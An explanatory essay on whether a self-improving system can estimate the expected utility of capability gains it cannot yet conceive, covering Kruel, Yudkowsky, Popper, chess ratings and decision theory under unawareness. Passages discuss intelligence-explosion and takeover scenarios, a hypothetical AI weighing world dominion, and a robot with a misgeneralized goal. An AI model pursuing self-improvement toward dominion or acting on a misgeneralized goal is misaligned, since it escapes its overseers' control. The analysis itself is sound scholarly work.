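# Forecasting the Value of Capability Gains That Cannot Yet Be Conceived

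## The question and the argument behind it

A capability gain is an increase in what a system, such as a person, a company or a computer program, can do. It can be anything from a small tuning step to a new kind of ability. Gains take time, money, computing power or attention, so a system that can improve itself must choose between spending its resources on its goals now and spending some of them on becoming more capable first. To choose well, it needs to forecast what the gain will require and what it will bring. This is often easy for small gains but may be very hard for large ones, which may depend on ideas the system does not have yet.

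Decision theorists usually compare options like these by expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Suppose a program has 100 hours of computing time, a goal of solving as many puzzles as possible, and a speed of one puzzle an hour. If it starts at once it will solve 100. Alternatively it can first spend 20 hours looking for a faster method, with an even chance of finding one that doubles its speed. If the search succeeds, the remaining 80 hours yield 160 puzzles. If it fails, they yield 80. The expected number is 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 80 = 120, so the search is worth it. Make the search twice as long and the expected number drops to 90, and the program should get on with its puzzles. In general, with T hours in hand, a search that takes c hours and a probability p of multiplying the speed by k, searching first pays when

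(T − c) × (1 + p(k − 1)) > T

Searching is more worthwhile when there is more time left. With 1,000 hours instead of 100, even the 40-hour search raises the expected total from 1,000 puzzles to 1,440. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro relies on this in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He argues that a system makes an efficiency improvement once and benefits for as long as it runs, so a chess robot would have reason to improve its search algorithm early. This is convincing for efficiency gains, because an engineer can describe a faster algorithm and estimate roughly what it would save. But using the inequality requires values for c, p and k, and it isn't obvious where a system would get them for a gain it cannot describe.

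The design space of a system is the set of all possible designs for it, and a search tries only a few of them. Some untried designs are easy to describe, such as the same program with twice the memory. Nobody may know how well that program would perform, but anyone can assign a probability to each possible result. An unknown unknown, by contrast, is a possibility that a system has not thought of and so has given no probability. The conceptual horizon is the limit of what a system can describe with its current concepts. Unknown unknowns may lie within this horizon, where the system has merely overlooked them, or beyond it, where the system lacks the concepts to describe them.

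### Kruel's argument

In 2011 Alexander Kruel used these ideas to argue against confidence in an intelligence explosion, a scenario in which an AI improves its own intelligence, uses the result to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses humans. Kruel posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He made part of the case in a comment thread and part in a post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), and presented it as doubts from someone without a background in AI research.

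Kruel separates small amplifications of intelligence, comparable to the difference between an average person and Marilyn vos Savant (a columnist famous for a very high IQ score), from a whole level, comparable to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. About levels the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Reaching the next level takes insights that no system at the present level has conceived.
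2. Nothing in design space marks where those insights lie. The system does not know where to look, how to recognise a relevant insight, what resources the search will take or how long it will last.
3. The cost of further improvement, and the distance to the next discovery that matters, may grow with each level.
4. So the system cannot estimate the expected utility of the next level.
5. A rational system puts its resources where it expects the best return. It may therefore have no reason to seek the next level, and may do better to pursue its goals directly or to buy something more predictable, such as better sensors.

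A system can find small amplifications by trying out altered designs and keeping the ones that work, but the next level is, in Kruel's phrase, "over its conceptual horizon".

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Kruel adds in a parenthesis that if the insights were within reach, the level would not count as a level above. This makes the premise safe but leaves open how many of the gains worth having are levels in that sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of the intelligence explosion, points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that chimpanzees cannot comprehend humans, although the two brain designs do not differ much. If so, an alteration that is easy to describe, such as more of the same tissue or the same program run faster, could produce abilities that nobody could have described beforehand. A reader of Kruel's post similarly objected that evolution arrived at human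 intelligence by trial and error, without conceiving of anything.

To support premise 2, Kruel imagines a Babylonian mathematician whose thinking is sped up a million times, and asks whether he would discover place-value notation within days, or quantum physics after a short while. The notation is a poor example, because Babylonian scribes already wrote numbers in a base-60 place-value system. Quantum physics is a better one, because the mathematician would have lacked the instruments and measurements as well as the idea. Kruel goes further and claims that intelligence and evolution both depend on "dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty". Readers replied that innovation is more frequent where there are more scientists with more time to think, which is hard to reconcile with pure chance. But both observations may be true. Each discovery may be a matter of luck while the rate of discovery,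 which a system could estimate, still responds to effort, just as buying more lottery tickets improves the chance of winning even though nobody can say which ticket will win.

Kruel illustrates the rising difficulty in premise 3 with a searchlight. In this analogy, greater intelligence makes the light brighter, but an intelligence explosion requires the beam's reach to grow faster than the gaps between discoveries. Kruel gives no measurements and says nobody knows whether more intelligence would keep yielding gains or soon hit diminishing returns.

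That admission creates a problem for the last two steps. A system that knew the resources required grow faster than the benefits would have a low estimate of the next level's expected utility. If it has no estimate, it has no more reason to decline the search than to start it. Kruel's conclusion therefore requires that the system expect a poor return or have some rule for choosing without an estimate. The post is worded carefully enough to allow for this, since it claims that an increase in intelligence "might not be instrumental", that is, might not serve the agent's goals.

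In 2011 Kruel asked, rhetorically, why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. DeepMind's program AlphaZero did so in 2017 by playing against itself, and became stronger than the best conventional chess program of the time. The lack of an example in 2011 was therefore weak evidence about how far away one was. This alone does not refute the whole argument, however. Kruel could describe the ability in one sentence six years before it existed, but nobody yet had a method or a good idea of how much work it would take to find one.

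### Replies from the same discussion

One commenter objected that it is always possible to assign a probability, even without a clue. The commenter imagined an AI that expects to gain dominion over the world from a vast increase in its intelligence, provided that the increase does not cost too much, does not take too long, and is as useful as it seems. If the AI gives each condition a probability of 50% and the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 12.5%. The commenter thought the true figure was easily above 5%, and that the expected utility could still be great because the prize is so large.

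This is arithmetically correct, and premise 4 fails if it means that no number can go into the formula. But the reply gives no reason to choose 50% over 5% or 0.05%. In the puzzle example, the 20-hour search is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 25%, so an arbitrary probability makes the program's decision arbitrary too. World dominion hides this difficulty because a prize that large makes almost any probability sufficient. The AI's list also contains only conditions that somebody had thought of, and how to allow for others is a separate problem in decision theory. The exchange also included advice to widen the confidence intervals. That is sensible for a forecast, but an expected utility is an average over the whole interval, and when the interval covers several orders of magnitude, its upper end largely determines the average.

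Yudkowsky is optimistic about unknown unknowns because a rational agent seeks out the good opportunities among them and leaves the bad ones alone. If an unexplored option is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, an agent that must take it blind expects 0, while one that can inspect it first and decline it if it is bad expects 5. On this view, ignorance of what is out there should raise the expected return. The calculation assumes that inspection is easy and reliable, which Kruel doubts. In the comment thread, Kruel argues that no intelligence can easily verify the workings of another one a level above it. Yudkowsky is also mainly concerned with what people should expect of an agent smarter than themselves, rather than with what an agent should expect of its own next step. He concedes that he is not sure how anyone could argue about such returns in a way that would show if there were none.

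The reader who wanted a probability for everything also replied that small improvements are easier to evaluate and carry out, and that a hundred of them should make a system very powerful. That depends on whether the gains shrink. A hundred successive gains of 5% multiply a capability by about 131. If the first gain is 5% and each later one is only 95% as large as the one before, a hundred gains multiply it by about 2.7, and further steps add almost nothing. The reader made the claim conditional on intelligence being "scalable" and named this as the biggest doubt about self-improvement. Kruel thought it unclear that many small steps would ever add up to a level, and asked whether a chimpanzee brain running a million times faster would quickly reach human intelligence. Still, the reply changes the decision, because a system that moves by small steps only has to value the next step, not the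 next level, though the steps may lead to a dead end.

For the *Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel asked Michael Littman, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University who works on reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or less than five years. Littman answered "epsilon", essentially zero. He did not think that introspection, even superhuman introspection, could greatly increase intelligence, because improvement involves trying things in the world and seeing what works. He argued that anything short of the real world is an approximation, which is good for proposing solutions but not sufficient for evaluating them. When Kruel specified an AI with a very fast internet connection and five years to work in, Littman raised his estimate to 1%, because five years leaves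 time for some experiments.

A commenter on the interview disagreed, arguing that physics and engineering are easier to formalise than most human skills and that computing power is the bottleneck for some of their problems, including protein folding. Computation did later solve much of the problem of predicting protein structures. But the program that did this, AlphaFold, had learned from structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades, so the case partly supports both sides. Littman's view supports Kruel only in part. If improvement depends on experiments, a system cannot work out the value of a gain by thought alone and has to wait for results. But those experiments also give it data about past attempts, so it has some basis for its guesses.

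### Four things to forecast

Kruel asks for a single number, the expected utility of the next level. That number depends on at least four unknowns, which may not be equally hard to forecast. The level is how capable the system will be, and the content is exactly what it will be able to do. The search cost is the time and resources needed to find the gain, and the payoff is how much the gain is worth to the system's goals. In 2011 somebody could have forecast that a self-taught chess program would overtake the conventional ones by 2020 (level) without knowing what moves it would play (content), how many years and processors it would take (search cost), or what use the result would be to anyone (payoff).

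In his interview, Littman made a forecast of level with almost no content. He gave a 10% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. Those dates now look late, but a single forecast like this is hard to mark right or wrong. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen. A forecaster can often pass this test by repeating the base rate, which is how often such events have happened before. Forecasts of level are therefore successful if they are calibrated over many cases and are also more accurate than a simple rule such as "next year's gain will equal the average of past years".

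Forecasts of what new abilities will be need a more modest standard. They should not have to describe an ability completely, because a complete description may amount to having the ability. A forecaster can list abilities that may appear, with a probability for each, and state the chance that the list omits the most important one. If forecasters put that chance at 30%, their lists should omit it in about three cases out of ten. The natural baseline to beat is a list of everything that present systems can almost do.

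The obvious test of search-cost forecasts is whether the true cost falls inside a forecaster's 80% intervals about 80% of the time, and whether those intervals are narrower than the spread of costs for earlier gains of similar size. But we never learn what success would have cost in an abandoned search, so records of earlier gains that contain only successes make search costs look lower than they are.

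Payoff depends on goals as much as on abilities. In Kruel's example, an AI whose task is to create ten paperclips could forecast a huge gain in level with perfect accuracy, yet the gain could be worthless for its task. Past payoffs can serve as a base rate here too, and calibration still matters, but the most important test is whether the forecast is good enough to decide on. This test can be surprisingly easy to pass. In the puzzle example, any probability of success from 26% to 100% leads to the same choice. A mistake close to the threshold hardly matters, since the search has an expected yield of 99.2 puzzles at 24% and 100.8 at 26%, compared with 100 without it. A program that estimates a 50% chance when the true chance is 5% does much worse, because it calculates an expected yield of 120 puzzles, starts the search, and ends up with 84 on average.

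## Predicting results without knowing the ideas that produce them

Kruel's first premise, that the next level depends on insights nobody has had yet, has a close relative in the philosophy of history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a theorist such as Marx can work out where society is going. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the argument in five steps, which run roughly like this:

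1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing because, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", since anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He admitted that this is not a logical proof, but said he had a formal one elsewhere, about whether a predictor can predict its own future results. Extracts in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* show that he still allowed economists to predict what will happen under stated conditions.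 He ruled out historical predictions only so far as new knowledge may affect the outcome.

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument a more concrete form in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines two people in the Old Stone Age, one of whom predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first has to describe rims, spokes and hubs, and in doing so invents the wheel, which leaves nothing to predict.

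Popper's version concerns what people can know, but people can often describe an idea long before anyone knows whether it is true. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. In 1990 they did not know that it existed, but they could say what they would see if it did, and they could give it a probability. Expected utility requires no more than that. MacIntyre's version is more serious for a system considering a capability gain because it concerns what people can describe. The system cannot assign probabilities to ideas beyond the conceptual horizon because it cannot describe them.

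But only the details of the wheel are hard to predict. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that people would some day find a way to move heavy loads with much less effort. That prediction needs no concepts beyond loads and effort, because it describes what the invention will do and not how it works. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* reports that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Similarly, mathematicians knew for more than 350 years exactly what a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would establish, but the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 uses concepts that nobody had in Fermat's time.

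The same article objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The objection seems logically sound. But the article also concedes that unforeseen knowledge has been plentiful in the past and probably will be again. That is a good reason to think Popper's conclusion matters, but anyone who accepts it is already predicting that new ideas will come, without predicting what they are.

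Some readers think Popper showed much more. *Humans and Future Communication Systems* says he proved that nobody can forecast scientific discoveries or technical instruments. It adds that the randomness of creative thought in the brain is a further obstacle. But randomness in single events need not prevent forecasts about large numbers of them. A physicist cannot say when a particular carbon-14 atom will decay, but can say that half of a large sample will have decayed after about 5,730 years. Radical ideas are harder to forecast this way because they are few and not much alike, which makes their averages poor guides.

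McDonough illustrates step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation and could not have known how farming would improve. But Malthus did allow for improvement, supposing in his 1798 essay that food production might rise by a fixed amount every 25 years. He needed only a better estimate of the total effect of future inventions, not a list of them, and his estimate was badly wrong. So even if Popper and MacIntyre are right, an idea's effects can in principle be forecast, but the forecasts may still be inaccurate.

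### Moves and results in chess

A weaker chess player cannot predict a stronger player's moves but can usually predict who will win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The rule is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about superhuman intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

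Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can always predict its moves, including the people who programmed it.

The restriction to complicated domains matters because in tic-tac-toe, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. A reader of the entry on Vinge's principle raised another exception, which is that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's program on paper and predict every move. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. The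 principle is therefore about forecasters with limited time. Any system considering a gain is in that position, because a forecast that takes longer than the search can't help it decide whether to search.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will reach. Suppose an onlooker at a chess game gives a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves at every turn, say 5% to each of 20, and another machine picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The onlooker has the same expectations about the next move of either machine, yet expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue probably means that its search found something better than the onlooker's favourite, while a strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder. Since the move probabilities are the same, the onlooker's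 confidence in Deep Blue must come from knowing that it picks moves for their effect on the result and is good at it.

Chess players can put a number on this confidence. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the players' ratings, a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. This is a score and not a chance of winning: 86 wins, 10 draws and 4 losses in 100 games also come to 91 points. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Nothing in the formula refers to openings, tactics or any other idea about how to play.

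After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant. With K = 20, a favourite who leads by 400 points gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat, so a rating that predicts badly changes quickly.

The formula can also be used for players who have never met. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 points above C, A should score 0.91 against C. Each 200-point gap corresponds to odds of about 3.16 to 1, and multiplying the two gives odds of about 10 to 1. This works to the extent that strength in chess is a single quantity that carries over from one opponent to another.

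### What an unprecedented gain lacks

A system that considers improving itself is like the weaker player in a chess game, and its future self is like the stronger one. But a chess forecast relies on past games, a fixed scale of outcomes and a known goal, and the system does not have all of these when it forecasts the results of its own improvement.

Forecasters have no past games by which to judge a future program, and this is their clearest disadvantage. When DeepMind began to train AlphaZero, the program had no rating, and nobody could calculate one before it had played. Forecasters can extrapolate from the ratings of earlier programs, but then they are assuming that the trend will continue. For a new kind of ability, there may be no earlier programs to rate.

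Chess has a fixed scale of outcomes, because its rules allow only a win, a draw or a loss, however well anyone plays. Outcomes in the world are harder to list, but people may already have a scale for a result when they don't understand what produces it. In Arbital's example, people in the eleventh century would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a clever way to cool a house, because they lacked the facts that explain why it works. They could still have felt that the room was cooler, and could have said beforehand what a cool house in August would be worth. This weakens Kruel's claim that a system would be unable to recognise a relevant insight. A system that fails to recognise an insight on paper may still recognise it in a trial, if it has the resources to run one.

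The scale stops working when a gain leads to results that the system cannot rank. A chimpanzee could perhaps see the value of the extra fruit that humans have, but it cannot judge the value of contracts or theorems.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting the behaviour of AI systems, warn against generalising from games, where we know the system's goal. We know that the next move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will bring it closer to winning, but we lack such knowledge of most trained systems. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Its builders think it values finding the square, but it may have learned to value the colour, and it starts painting the floor once it has access to red paint. They also argue that if a system's goal is just a summary of how it behaves, predicting behaviour from that goal would be circular. That seems too strong,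 since an Elo rating is a summary of past results and predicts future ones quite well. But such summaries can fail in situations unlike those that produced them, as the robot example shows.

A system evaluating its own gain has an advantage over outside observers because it can value the result by its current goals, but it must still assume that the improved version will pursue them. That assumption is harder to check because, by Vinge's principle, anyone who approves the design of a more intelligent successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves either, but they could approve its design because they understood how it chose them. Whether a system could prove how its successor will choose its actions is a separate mathematical question.

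### Returns from unknown options

In chess, a surprising move by the stronger side is usually good for that side. Yudkowsky's optimism about unknown unknowns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a similar basis. He acknowledges that new knowledge can be bad news. Physicists now accept restrictions that were unknown in the nineteenth century, such as the speed-of-light limit. The world may also contain investments worse than anyone has imagined, such as a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. But an intelligent agent will not sign that contract, so the bad options do not cancel out the good ones.

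If inspection is free and accurate, an agent that already has an option worth v and can inspect an unknown one worth X ends up with whichever is larger, so on average it gets at least v. In the earlier example, an option worth either +10 or −10 was worth 5 to an agent that could decline it. If the agent needs only one good option, two such options are worth 7.5 and three are worth 8.75, because each extra option halves the chance that they are all bad. A wider spread also raises the value, so a single option worth +100 or −100 is worth 50.

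The resources spent on searching can reverse this. Suppose a good option is worth 10 and each inspection uses up 1. If half of the options are good, inspecting one yields 5 − 1 = 4 on average. If only one in a hundred is good, it yields 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the agent loses by searching even though it never accepts a bad option. Yudkowsky's point about choosing well applies only after the agent has inspected an option.

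Yudkowsky himself describes such a world, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Its search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy discoveries soon run out, so w units of work on self-improvement return only about log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units return 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 and repeating the calculation gives 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. He rejects the scenario, partly because human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. The argument from unknown options is separate from this evolutionary argument and cannot replace it.

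Bad options that look good cause a different problem. Take the +10 and −10 options again, and suppose the agent's test gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If half of the options are good, 90% of those that pass are good, and accepting one gains 8 on average. If one in a hundred is good, only about 8% of those that pass are good, and accepting one loses 8.3 on average. An agent that knows how rare good options are will decline even those that pass, but an agent that wrongly thinks half are good will accept them, expecting to gain 8 each time. With unknown unknowns, the agent has no reliable figure for how rare good options are.

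A wider search can add to the error. If 1,000 options are all worth nothing, and the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking option will seem to be worth about 32. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. An agent that knows about it can lower its estimates, but the right correction depends on how much the options really differ, which the agent may also not know.

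Yudkowsky could reply that an agent more intelligent than us will presumably test options better than we do. This is reasonable for an observer who has seen the agent choose well, as chess players had with Deep Blue. A system deciding on its own next capability gain cannot use this reply so easily, because it has to search for the gain and test what it finds with its current abilities.

Yudkowsky also worries that the argument seems impossible to defeat. Whatever limit somebody proposes, a believer can answer that a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it that nobody has thought of. Believers could give the same answer in a world where no such options existed, so he calls the argument "insensitive to reality". He therefore makes the rest of his case without it and chooses a policy that does not depend much on how large the unknown returns are. He also denies that unknown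 unknowns justify extreme confidence, such as certainty that a being slightly more intelligent than humans would take over the universe in five seconds.

Yudkowsky's paper contains two ways to check the argument against evidence. One is to ask what traces an unknown option would leave. If faster-than-light travel were possible by any means, it would be even harder to explain why no other civilisation has reached us, so their absence is some evidence that nobody will ever discover such a means. The other is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that the next advance in AI is unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion, since none has so far.

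A system could apply the rule to its own searches by counting how often one turned up a valuable option that was not on its list beforehand. After ten searches that found no such option, the rule gives the next search about an 8% chance of finding one, and after a hundred, about 1%, so the case for expecting good surprises weakens as failures accumulate. But the rule treats the next search as similar to the earlier ones, and someone who believes in unknown options can always argue that the next search will reach a part of design space that the others did not explore.

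## Putting a value on outcomes nobody can describe

A count of past surprises gives a rough chance of another one, but an expected utility also requires a value for each outcome, and it is hard to see how anyone could value an outcome they cannot describe. The usual theory assumes that this problem never arises. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, a decision-maker starts with a list of states of the world, each a description of reality "leaving no relevant feature undescribed" (quoted in Walker and Dietz, 2018, *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*). Anyone who knew the true state would also know what every available action leads to.

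The list has to be complete because the probabilities on it add up to 1. The puzzle-solving program gives a 50% chance to finding a method that doubles its speed and a 50% chance to finding nothing. That leaves zero probability for every other result, including a method for a kind of puzzle that the program has never been able to attempt. Its forecast of 120 puzzles is therefore correct only if nothing off the list can happen. Ordinary learning does not fix the omission, because Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, only moves probability among the possibilities already on the list.

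Many people know that there are possibilities they haven't thought of. Decision theorists call this awareness of unawareness. For example, a doctor who prescribes a newly approved drug can't name the side effects that might be discovered over the next ten years, but wouldn't be surprised if some were.

### A catch-all outcome

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) represents this knowledge with a catch-all outcome, x, which means "none of the above". It stands for everything not on the agent's list, whether that turns out to be one thing, many things or nothing.

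Their example has two drugs for the same condition. Doctors have used the old drug for some time, while the new one has only just gained approval but did better in tests. Each drug may succeed or fail, and each may also have a long-term effect that nobody has thought of. A state specifies what both drugs would do, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
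| Old drug | success | failure | success | failure | x | x | success | failure | x |
| New drug | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | x | x | x |

The agent can describe s1 to s4 completely. The other five contain x, so the agent can describe s5 to s8 only in part and s9 not at all.

Economists usually infer an agent's probabilities and values from its choices between bets, and Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled once the facts are in. This excludes any bet that pays x in s1 to s4. If both drugs succeed and nothing new is discovered, for example, nobody can deliver "a consequence that no one has heard of". For the same reason, an agent cannot choose to receive x for certain. But a bet may pay x in s5 to s9, because in those states somebody has discovered a new consequence, so the promise to deliver it has a definite meaning.

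Karni and Vierø prove that if an agent's preferences among the remaining bets satisfy seven conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising ordinary expected utility over all nine states. Most of the conditions are familiar from standard theory, such as that preferences never run in a circle. A less familiar condition is that the agent's ranking of payoffs in the states containing x must not depend on what the bet pays in the other states. The theorem yields a unique probability for every state and a value for every outcome, including a number u\*(x) for the catch-all.

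These numbers can be inferred from an agent's choices. Suppose success has a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, and the agent is offered a bet that yields success if anything unforeseen turns up and failure otherwise. If it finds this bet as attractive as a lottery with a 10% chance of success, it gives the five states containing x a total probability of 10%. Comparing two bets that differ only in those five states gives u\*(x). In those states, one bet yields x, the newly discovered consequence, and the other yields a lottery with a known chance of success. If the agent is indifferent when that chance is 30%, u\*(x) is 0.3. An agent that fears the unknown may rate x below failure. If it is indifferent between a certain failure and a lottery that gives success one time in three and x two times in three, u\*(x) is −0.5, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0.

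Suppose a patient gives the old drug a 60% chance of success and, because it has been used for years, no chance of an unforeseen effect. The patient gives the new drug a 65% chance of success, a 25% chance of failure and a 10% chance of x. The old drug is worth 0.60 and the new one 0.65 + 0.10 × u\*(x), so the new drug is better if u\*(x) is greater than −0.5. A patient for whom x is worth −1 values the new drug at 0.55 and takes the old one. Without x, the same patient would take the new drug because it has the better chance of success.

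This also lets an observer detect awareness of unawareness. A patient might bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed than the old one and still take the old one. That choice would make no sense if the patient considered only success and failure, so Karni and Vierø conclude that such a patient must be allowing for some other outcome.

Karni and Vierø object to adding an "other" entry to Savage's list because the standard models would then treat that entry, x, like any known prize, which an agent could choose to receive for certain. These models also fix the list of states in advance, so they cannot represent the chance of a discovery or how that chance changes after one is made.

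Walker and Dietz doubt that agents who know they are unaware of some possibilities must maximise expected utility. They imagine an oil trader who can win $100 by betting either that a horse will win its race or that an oil investment will pay more than $1.1 million. The trader understands what decides the race but not everything that moves the price of oil, and so prefers the bet on the horse. Offered the opposite bets, the trader still prefers the horse, now betting that it will lose. No probabilities can justify both choices, because if the horse is more likely to win than the investment is to pay more than $1.1 million, it must be less likely to lose than the investment is to fall short. Walker and Dietz think the trader may reasonably want to avoid bets on things they do not understand, which they call ignorance aversion. This is plausible as psychology, but the case for it as good policy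 is weaker. The two horse bets together pay exactly $100 whatever happens, and so do the two oil bets, so a trader who would pay extra for each horse bet gets nothing for the extra money.

### How beliefs change after a discovery

Discovering a new consequence adds to the states the agent considers possible, whereas ordinary evidence rules some out. In the example of the two drugs, one discovery raises the number of states from 9 to 16, because each drug now has four possible results instead of three.

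Karni and Vierø use a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative odds. Suppose a patient gives a drug a 60% chance of success, a 30% chance of failure and a 10% chance of x. Researchers then discover that such drugs can cause a nerve disorder, which the patient counts as a separate outcome. The rule allows any of these revisions:

| | Success | Failure | Nerve disorder | None of the above |
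|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 60% | 30% | – | 10% |
| Sense of ignorance shrinks | 60% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Sense of ignorance is constant | 54% | 27% | 9% | 10% |
| Sense of ignorance grows | 48% | 24% | 8% | 20% |

Success remains twice as likely as failure in every row. The last column is the agent's sense of ignorance, which an observer could measure by how much the agent will bet that something unforeseen will happen.

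This figure can rise even though the agent has just learned something. Karni and Vierø point out that whether it does depends on the discovery. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found. But the discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions in biology and raised many more that nobody could have asked before. An agent that has just made a discovery may likewise see for the first time how much it had been missing. The theory allows both reactions and gives no reason to prefer either, so the agent can't use it to determine whether its next discovery should make it more or less confident that it has found everything.

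Keeping the odds between old possibilities constant is more controversial. In their short book *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, for two reasons set out in Elmitt's (2023) review. First, a new idea may be evidence about the old possibilities, in which case their odds ought to change. Second, Steele and Stefánsson define a possibility by whether each proposition the agent has thought of is true or false in it, so a new proposition alters every possibility.

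*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who believes there is a 1/2 chance of having disease A, 1/4 of having B and 1/4 of having C. The doctor then explains that C comes in two variants, which the patient had never heard of, and that the tests rule out one of them. If the patient splits C's probability equally between the variants and removes the excluded one, the probabilities become 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C. A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice. Piermont's general rule preserves the odds between possibilities that the news leaves fully intact. If the news cuts across every category the agent had, which Piermont calls a paradigm shift, none of them is intact and the old odds can change in almost any way. Reverse Bayesianism therefore seems reasonable when a discovery adds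 one more item to a list, such as another side effect. It is much less reliable when the discovery is a new way of thinking, which is what Kruel expected the next level of intelligence to require.

### Choosing actions for their surprises

Some actions are more likely than others to lead to a discovery. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, put this into a formula for an agent that acts repeatedly and learns from the results. Their agent has several models of what causes what and gives each a probability. A surprise is an observation that none of those models could have produced. The value of an action a is

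V(a) = ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (ordinary value of a)

where ξ(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that a leads to a surprise, and v\* is its best guess at the value of a paradigm shift that makes it abandon its present beliefs. The ordinary value includes the immediate payoff and, at a discount, what the agent expects to gain from later choices.

Ignore the later choices for now, and suppose that option A has a known value of 10 and a 1% chance of a surprise, while option B has a known value of 6 and a 20% chance. Then

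V(A) = 0.01 × v\* + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 + 0.01v\*

V(B) = 0.2 × v\* + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 + 0.2v\*

B is better when 0.19v\* is greater than 5.1, so v\* must exceed about 26.8. A surprise therefore has to be worth more than four times B's ordinary result. This threshold depends heavily on ξ. If B's chance of a surprise is only 10%, v\* must exceed 50, and if it is 40%, about 16.2 is enough. The threshold also depends on the alternative. If A has a known value of 7 instead of 10, the threshold for the original B drops to about 11.2. Halpern and colleagues note that the unknown becomes attractive only when the known options are poor.

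The formula has the same v\* for every action, just as Karni and Vierø have a single u\*(x). Vierø, who helped to develop both models, criticises the single u\*(x) in *Lost in objective translation* (2022). People may expect pleasant surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and unpleasant ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. Surprises from the same activity can also be good or bad. For example, an unexpected side effect can be useful, as when researchers testing sildenafil for angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) noticed that it caused erections, which led to its sale as Viagra. Vierø therefore lets an agent have several unknowns in mind, such as "something good" and "something terrible". However, outsiders can verify that something new has happened, but not which of these the agent had expected or how the agent feels about the result. In the formula,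 an agent could give each action its own v\*. If surprises from A are worth 0 on average and those from B are worth 20, V(A) is 9.9 and V(B) is 8.8, so A is still better.

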